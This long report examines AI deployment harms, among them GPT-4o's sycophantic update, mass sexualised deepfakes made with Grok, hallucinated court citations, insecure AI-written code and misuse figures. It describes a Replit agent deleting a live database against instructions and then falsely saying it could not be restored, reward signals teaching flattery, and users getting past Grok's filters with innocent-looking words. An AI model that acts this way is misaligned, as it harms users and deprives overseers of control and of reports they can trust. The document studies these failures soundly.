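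To improve a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

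A model can learn to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user approval for the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

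Before OpenAI released the update, it looked good in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. A model that has learned to win approval should get good ratings even if its advice has become worse.

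Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. However, OpenAI did not require updates to pass a sycophancy test before launch. Faced with good results and a few people's unease, it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

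OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a very large number of people may have used the faulty version. Even so, this is good evidence that a company can catch and correct a visible fault in a hosted model within days of release.

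The episode also warns that small changes can have unexpected effects. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. The April update seemed to fit that description, since OpenAI expected it to be so subtle that the company did not announce it in advance.

Emotional reliance develops more slowly, and OpenAI foresaw it much earlier, but the company did not foresee how soon so many people would be exposed to it. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that people might form social relationships with the model and have less need for human company. Some early testers had talked to it as if they shared a bond, and OpenAI said it needed to study what might happen over longer periods. Yet in May 2025 OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had not been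 "a primary focus", and that people had started using ChatGPT for it much more over the previous year.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide over months of conversations. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so restoring the earlier version could not have fixed whatever part that version played in his death. Lawyers filed seven more suits over ChatGPT in November 2025, four of them concerning suicides. Families have brought similar cases against the chatbot companion maker Character.AI and its partner Google, according to rokosbas' early 2026 newsletter article *When Grok Becomes A Liability*.

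A lawsuit doesn't show that a chatbot caused a death. But the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues that a third of Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide went badly in 2025 suggests a problem far wider than one faulty update. Developers foresaw both the sycophancy and the reliance but didn't prevent them. OpenAI corrected the sudden increase in sycophancy within days because it was easy to see and an earlier version was available to restore. Reliance that builds up over months isn't easy to see, and there is no earlier version to restore.

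### Grok: what xAI expected

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use through its own app and website or on the social network X. On X, they can also mention @Grok in a public conversation to get a reply there. From late December 2025, users had Grok alter photos of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses.

The best evidence of what xAI expected comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on an inquiry under Canada's private-sector privacy law. xAI's rules already banned users from sexualising children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". In an internal privacy assessment, xAI had written that someone could use a model like Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the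 occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk because of its safeguards.

Those safeguards suited a small number of abusers. xAI restricted how much people could do without logging in, so anyone who misused Grok would probably need an account that xAI could block. It also filtered requests and images, partly by looking for words such as "child", and compared images with databases of known child abuse material. But a newly generated image is not in any database, and users got past the word filters with innocent-looking terms such as "floss". Blocking accounts is also far too slow when many people misuse the system at once.

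xAI also decided that it did not need a separate assessment for the @Grok account, because the account only gave people another way to use existing features. The Privacy Commissioner disagreed, since images made in Grok's own app stay private unless the user shares them, while @Grok posts them where anyone following the conversation can see them. X had a similar gap. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under EU law mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

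Other people at the two companies had been more worried. Former employees told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. From spring 2025 onwards, a person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025 a post on X about such requests received more than 27 million views. For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, and X's safety staff had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

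These accounts come mostly from unnamed former employees, who may have grievances, and xAI did not respond to the reporters. But the post was public, and xAI had named the danger in its own assessment, so by December both companies had good reason to expect the abuse.

### Grok: three million images in eleven days

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they learned of sexual images made with Grok on 28 December and began investigating that day. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the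 nine days after.

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Using an AI tool, the Center judged 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million among all 4.6 million. It judged that 101 (0.5%) showed sexualised children, which implies about 23,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these figures.

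The sample was large enough that chance alone would typically move the first figure by only about 30,000 images in either direction. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on just 101 images. Allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors by the AI tool could add to this uncertainty.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted realistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or in swimwear. It did not look at what users had asked for. The 3 million therefore includes pictures of imaginary people and perhaps some that people made of themselves, as Musk did. Nobody assessed consent, so the figure isn't an estimate of non-consensual images.

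Conger and colleagues got a lower figure because they counted only images of women. They had AI models classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) measured how many images showed people in "minimal attire" but did not estimate a total.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
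|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 65% | About 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

In all three counts, such images made up a large part of what Grok was producing. The Center's count begins on 29 December, the day after the companies say they became aware of the problem. All of the estimated 3 million images therefore appeared after the company that could have switched the feature off knew that people were abusing it.

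### Grok: the restrictions and the retest

On 8 January, xAI stopped @Grok from responding to requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. (Engadget dates the second change to 9 January.) On 14 January, xAI extended the deepfake ban to Grok's other versions. X's public statement that day was narrower in one respect, as it described blocking images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Mahima Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

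Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested the new restrictions. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and falsely said that the people shown had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 cases between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced the images in 29 of 43 cases. The fall from 82% to 67% may reflect some improvement, but with so few tests it could also be chance.

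The companies blamed "adversarial users" who deliberately got around the safeguards, and some users did. But the reporters stated their purpose openly and usually got the images anyway. When they tried identical or nearly identical requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined every one. Grok's users made such images as soon as they had an easy way to. xAI and its three rivals had all foreseen this harm, and the rivals had already found ways to block these requests, but xAI did not prevent it.

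Grok has since improved, though it is hard to tell by how much. In March 2026, X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half, but did not say from what number. In June, researchers told WIRED that new filters seemed to have reduced images that undress real people, but the magazine still found dozens of non-consensual sexual images and videos on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. That month, the Commissioner found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed, saying they were taking all reasonable steps.

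### The election disinformation that did not arrive

Malicious use is not always worse than people expect. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing AI-generated content and the billions of people who were about to vote. That month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, and this looked like the start of what the Forum had described.

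The expected surge in AI-generated election misinformation did not occur in 2024. Meta reported that December that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's major elections. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

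Safeguards may have helped. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the US election, though many of these may have been jokes. But anyone could download an image generator without such limits, which suggests that the scale of the threat was overestimated more than that safeguards prevented harm. Meta's figure is limited because fact-checkers examine only a small share of posts and can't see private messages. It also doesn't cover later elections, in which people have had much better tools.

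The forecast resembles OpenAI's early fears about GPT-2 and GPT-3. In all three cases, people focused on political propaganda, and they may have overestimated how much a shortage of convincing text or pictures had limited propagandists. By contrast, digitally undressing a classmate or a celebrity in a photo used to require some skill or a specialist website, and Grok removed that obstacle for anyone with an X account.

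### Failures of foresight and failures of decision

Of the four releases, only GPT-3 went wrong mainly because its developer looked for the wrong thing. With GPT-2, as with the 2024 elections, people predicted more harm than occurred. With GPT-4o and Grok, people inside the companies had described or sensed the problem before the release, and the main mistake was going ahead anyway.

This count depends on how specific a prediction has to be. xAI foresaw sexual deepfakes but not millions of them, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem but could not say what it was. If foresight has to include the scale of a harm, both cases also count as failures of foresight. Each kind of failure also makes the other more likely. xAI had little reason to delay the button while it rated the risk as low, and a company with two or three people on its AI safety team is likely to underestimate risks.

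These cases are not a random sample, so their proportions can't be applied to AI releases in general. The cases are famous, three of the four releases came from one company, and only GPT-2 eventually became available for anyone to download. A release that goes well because its developer fixed a fault beforehand rarely attracts a regulator or a team of reporters. Of the five major updates that OpenAI counted to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, only the one it withdrew became widely known.

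Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After a scandal, journalists search for the employee who objected, but few people look for one after an uneventful launch. If some testers feel that a model is slightly off before every release, a manager can learn very little from the same remark before a bad one. A company would have to record such remarks for every launch, including the ones that turned out fine, to judge how much weight they deserve.

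## Do users and organisations notice AI errors and correct for them?

The argument for wide access depends on users and deployers as well as developers. When asked to imagine what AI might do wrong, ordinary people name harms that many experts have neglected. But they are much worse at catching a particular error in work they want to finish.

### What ordinary people expected to go wrong

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited from ten groups defined by age and ethnicity. Participants read about an AI system much like today's chatbots and a far more capable one from five to ten years in the future. Each chose the task they thought AI would change most and described how people could suffer if someone misused AI for that task or if AI did it badly. They also described what people would gain and lose if nobody ever used AI for the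 task.

When participants considered misuse and unintended consequences, 35% described social or psychological harms, such as manipulation and damage to mental health. Just under a third described economic harms, and 17% physical ones. Mun and colleagues say regulators and academics had largely overlooked the psychological harms. The participants identified this kind of danger fairly early, more than a year before parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide.

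They also worried about depending on AI too much. Almost 10% mentioned overreliance as a result of misuse or unintended consequences, whereas it made up only 0.6% of the risks developers mentioned in model cards. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of mentions, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest users think about this danger more than developers do.

Participants also seldom raised AI's environmental harms or the treatment of the workers who label its training data, both of which experts often discuss. The survey asked them to think of harms, and many of their answers were too general to act on. Someone who writes that AI could harm mental health has not predicted which product will do so, or how. GPT-4 sorted about three-quarters of the answers into categories, and its choices agreed only moderately with those of human readers, so small differences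 between the percentages mean little.

Foreseeing a harm also didn't make people much more likely to oppose the technology. In the end, 83% of participants thought developers should build the application they had chosen. Their verdicts had no statistically clear link with how bad they thought its misuse or failure would be, and depended most on what people would lose without the application. This may be sensible, since a useful product can be worth some risk, but it means users who foresee a harm may still want the product that causes it.

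### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called "hallucinations". In law, these are often citations of court decisions that don't exist. Lawyers have strong reasons to learn to avoid this error, because an opponent or judge can look up the cited case, the court's ruling on the error is usually public, and the person who filed the false citation may have to pay.

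The first widely known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

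Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, had hoped the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called this hope naive.

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a database that mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. By the end of 2025, it contained 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The count reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 in November, when Robert interviewed Charlotin for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

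New cases have become less frequent, however. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, which would mean about 200 for the full quarter at the same pace.

Some of this fall may disappear if Charlotin later finds more cases from the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database contained only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. The third-quarter total would have to rise by 23% to match the current figure for the first quarter.

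### Why the number of cases rose and then fell

Wider use of AI explains part of the rise. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at law firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But if use kept growing during 2026 while cases fell, a smaller share of uses must have led to a recorded error.

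Courts have probably also become better at detecting false citations. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, lets anyone check a citation for free against more than 18 million real ones. Such tools increase the number of false citations on record when judges use them, and reduce it when lawyers use them before filing. Better detection could therefore have contributed to both the rise and the fall, but only the lawyers' checks would mean that users had learned to correct AI's errors.

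Some lawyers have not learned from AI errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited a made-up case, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then cited more non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case, which reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search. Someone who finds a case this way may not think they are using AI, so warnings about chatbots may not reach them. That same autumn, the list of suspected and confirmed British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100.

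But the total can grow without the same people repeating the mistake. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves in court, although more than 800 involve lawyers. Many people who represent themselves will go to court only once, so they may never file another document after being penalised. Even lawyers have received fairly moderate penalties, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026).

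Charlotin attributes most of the recent fall to better AI models and tools. If that is correct, developers did more than users to reduce the error. The timing is consistent with this, because the number of cases kept rising after courts began punishing lawyers in 2023. However, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that free and cheap models were probably not hallucinating less often in legal work, although models had improved at checking citations. Better AI may therefore have helped people with paid tools more than those who can't afford a lawyer and rely on a free chatbot.

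The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks describes research on AI-written legal briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A database search quickly shows whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Only a lawyer who knows the client's situation is likely to notice a harmful concession.

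The recorded cases are also a tiny share of all litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counted about one for every 41,000 cases filed in the United States since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that this count includes only errors that somebody caught. The rate must also be higher among people who used AI, because the filed cases include an unknown number in which nobody did. Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts.

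More use and better detection probably drove most of the growth, and better tools probably contributed more to the fall than fear of punishment did. Courts have kept this error fairly small because judges and opposing lawyers already had the job of checking filings, whereas most AI users have nobody whose job is to look for their mistakes.

### How well people judge AI's help

Programmers also check one another's work, but some errors in code have no visible effect until an attacker finds them. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours to solve security-related programming problems. Two-thirds were undergraduates. The researchers randomly chose 33 participants to have access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the internet.

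On four of the five problems that the researchers analysed, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often. In one problem, participants had to write a program that could open files in one folder but nowhere else. 12% of people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it. For a problem about digitally signing messages, the figures were 3% and 21%. Results on the fifth problem were mixed.

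People with the assistant still rated their answers as more secure, on average, for every problem. Those who trusted it least tended to write the safest code. One participant got code from the assistant, fixed an error, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed. But the tests didn't cover security, and the code was insecure. Feedback of this kind can make people more confident without making them more careful about security.

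The experiment was so small that each person in the group without AI accounted for 7 percentage points of that group's results. When Perry and colleagues combined all five problems and adjusted for experience, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Other early experiments produced conflicting results on whether AI made code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) notes that the findings vary with the tool and the difficulty of the task.

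Codex is now very old, but later models have not solved the problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a test in which researchers attacked programs that AI models had written for web servers. The attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly. In another test, most of the working code from AI agents was insecure, even when the request included hints about the danger. Both tests are older than the review, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

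Professional programmers don't reliably correct for AI errors. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 software engineers at work and found that AI assistants left out security protections unless the engineers asked for them, so the engineers had to think of the danger first. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped careful review and rated AI-written code as safer than human code. Other research, cited in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), found that developers distrusted the security of AI-written code but still rarely found problems in it.

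People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Programmers do each task only once, so outside an experiment they can't compare how long it takes with and without AI.

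METR's later results, published in February 2026, were more favourable to AI. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use newer tools, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. Many programmers had also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. By then, a programmer who believed AI saved time was probably right, but this may have been because the tools had improved. It does not show that programmers had become better at judging them.

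### What organisations check

Organisations have some advantages over individual users. They can test a system before adopting it, pay specialists to monitor it and limit what it can do. But they may focus on risks other than errors. Security research cited in *Usage, Effects and Requirements* found that organisations worried mainly about leaking private data, and less about whether AI-written code was secure. Companies that only used an AI system also disclosed its risks to investors less often than the companies that supplied it.

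IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* surveyed 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 63% had no policy on governing AI or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for staff using AI without approval. Thirteen per cent of the organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of that group lacked proper controls on access to AI.

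These figures probably overstate how careless organisations are in general, because every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach. IBM also sells security products. The 97% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations that avoided AI breaches lacked the same controls. Still, the survey suggests that many organisations had adopted AI before deciding who should check it, and that those with a written policy often did not look for violations.

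Limits on access matter more when an AI agent can take actions itself. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose software lets people create programs by describing them. Although Lemkin had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, it deleted his live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

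Lemkin noticed the damage quickly and described it publicly. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating customers' test databases from the ones their live products use. Software engineers have long kept the two apart, so this kind of accident was foreseeable. Lemkin had relied on an instruction to the agent, which could still delete the data. Replit could introduce the new protection for all its customers because it ran the service. Here a user and a developer corrected an error together, although the outcome might have been worse if the deletion had been permanent or had gone unnoticed.

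### When nobody in a team is responsible for safety

Some organisations now give a task to several AI agents at once, perhaps expecting them to catch one another's mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

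In one of their experiments, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and missing a case would be fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

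Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager gave each of eight coders one part of the work. The researchers usually ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, or 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

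Agents in the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each coder had a narrow assignment, and no one was responsible for whether the whole program was safe. Psychologists call this "diffusion of responsibility" and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help a stranger because other people are present.

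Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' programs did. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random, and the AI model that identified them from records of the agents' work knew how each program had performed.

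Changing how the team worked provides better evidence. In one version, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and let that coder change anyone's work. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases that teams caught by 26 percentage points, although it worked unevenly for two of the models. Combining this role with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably and raised the share by 32 points. The specification seemed to make the agents more cautious, but didn't make them test the program more often.

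Having agents review each other's code did not consistently help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Deployers could therefore be wrong to assume that more reviewers will mean fewer errors.

The gap between teams and single agents varied by task. In a second experiment, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting more readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 percentage points. The other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well than it had on the sepsis task. An organisation can't safely predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the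 team on a different task.

All the agents ran on Anthropic's models, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting goals. An agent that stays within its assignment is often doing what its user wants, and one that freely rewrote other agents' work could cause different problems. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to teams of people. But deployers already decide how to divide work among their agents, so they could try appointing a safety lead with little extra effort.

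### When people learn from AI's errors

People are most likely to learn from an AI error when they find out quickly, the error is obvious, and they are harmed by it themselves. The deletion of Lemkin's database met all three conditions. Insecure code often meets none of them, because the flaw may stay hidden for years and the losses may fall on the programmer's customers.

Experiments suggest that feedback and financial incentives help people catch AI errors, but don't guarantee that they will. Scientific American describes a study at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people did a series of tasks with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Telling them after each answer whether it was correct and paying them for correct answers each made them less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, but neither stopped them completely. Few jobs provide such quick and regular feedback, so people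 may catch fewer errors at work.

People can care about getting the right answer and still follow bad advice from a machine. In a simulation of drone warfare, participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The participants' first judgments were mostly accurate, but they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. They had seen pictures of the destruction a mistake could cause, and the researchers thought they were taking the task seriously. But they had no way to find out that the robot's answers were random.

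General warnings have mixed results too. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often made mistakes when summarising academic sources or doing complex mathematics. The warning made students more likely to check the summaries, but had no significant effect on how often they checked the mathematics. Some students already trusted AI to do mathematics well, and some said they had too little time to check.

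Errors can become harder to notice as AI improves. Suppose an assistant gets one answer in five wrong. Anyone who checks 50 answers is almost certain to find a mistake and will probably remain careful. If it gets one in 200 wrong, there is a 78% chance that all 50 will be correct (0.995⁵⁰). The user could then reasonably stop checking and miss the remaining errors. For many purposes this would still be a great improvement, because far fewer answers would be wrong. But not checking is dangerous when a single error can do serious damage.

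One way to deal with AI errors is to choose tasks in which people can easily notice and tolerate them. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied 261 kinds of cases in which AI had caused harm without being deliberately misused, along with hundreds of other uses of AI. They recommend that, before building a system, developers compare how well it is likely to work with how well it needs to work. Speech recognition that makes occasional errors is good enough for voicemail, because the listener can usually understand the message anyway. It would be unsuitable for transcribing a trial, where the exact words matter and a judge who reads the transcript months later may have no reason to suspect an error.

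## Can careful users and quick defenders contain a harmful minority?

People who misuse AI have no wish to notice or correct the harm they cause, so the argument for wide access depends on everyone else containing them. Even if people behave well on average, that may not be enough when a very large number of them have access.

### A small share of a large number

OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that 1.2 billion people use its products each week. If one in a million of them set out to do serious harm, that would be 1,200 people. If OpenAI stopped 99% of those, 12 would remain.

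Both rates are invented, and how much the 12 matter depends on what each can do. If each cheated ten victims out of $1,000, the public would lose $120,000, which is very little for a service of that size. But if one of them started an epidemic, the harm would be enormous.

It also matters whether the 99% refers to people or to attempts, because someone whose request a model refuses can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, a person who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, so about 760 of the 1,200 would get through. A company that allowed each person only five attempts would cut that number to about 59, as long as nobody could open a second account.

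AI may also increase the damage one person can do. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes a criminal operation that broke into computer systems on a large scale, stole passwords and similar secrets, and used AI to help collect and sort them. The investigators traced the operation to a single operator.

### What people are known to have done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that criminals and government-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. Fraud, scams and the manipulation of particular victims made up about two-thirds of the malicious use in the incidents that Rao and colleagues compared with model cards.

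AI developers publish threat reports on the misuse they detect. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them before Anthropic shut the group out.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers attempts to use its models for biological research that could have harmful applications. The company said it disrupted the activity in each case, strengthened its defences and, where appropriate, told the authorities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* concludes that such risks remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards.

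The report is good evidence that a company can catch some misuse of a model it hosts. But Anthropic could include only the cases it had noticed, and it chose the most notable and novel of those. A company could truthfully say it disrupted every case it found whether it detected nine in ten misusers or one in ten. Anthropic also acknowledges that beneficial and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart, so some of the people in the report may have had good intentions. Threat reports don't cover what people do with downloaded models.

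### When one developer's mistake is enough

Developers can also release something dangerous without meaning any harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate a general problem. Several people can each take some action alone, and it will affect everyone. Each wants to act only if the action is good for all, but can only estimate whether it is. If the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is:

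P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one of them releases is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This can happen even if none of them is greedy or reckless and their estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic developer can release without the others' agreement.

A mistaken release becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3. With 29 developers and the same 10% error rate, the chance of at least one mistaken release is about 95%.

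By the same formula, having many outsiders look for flaws helps, because only one of them needs to succeed. Adding people hurts when one mistake is enough to cause harm.

The formula assumes that developers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they read the same research and often run similar tests. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance would be about 38%.

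Developers can also weaken the curse deliberately. They can share their evidence before deciding, although this may not produce agreement, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share. Or each can ask what being the only one in favour would suggest about its own judgment. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think the prize is worth, because the winner is often whoever overestimated it most.

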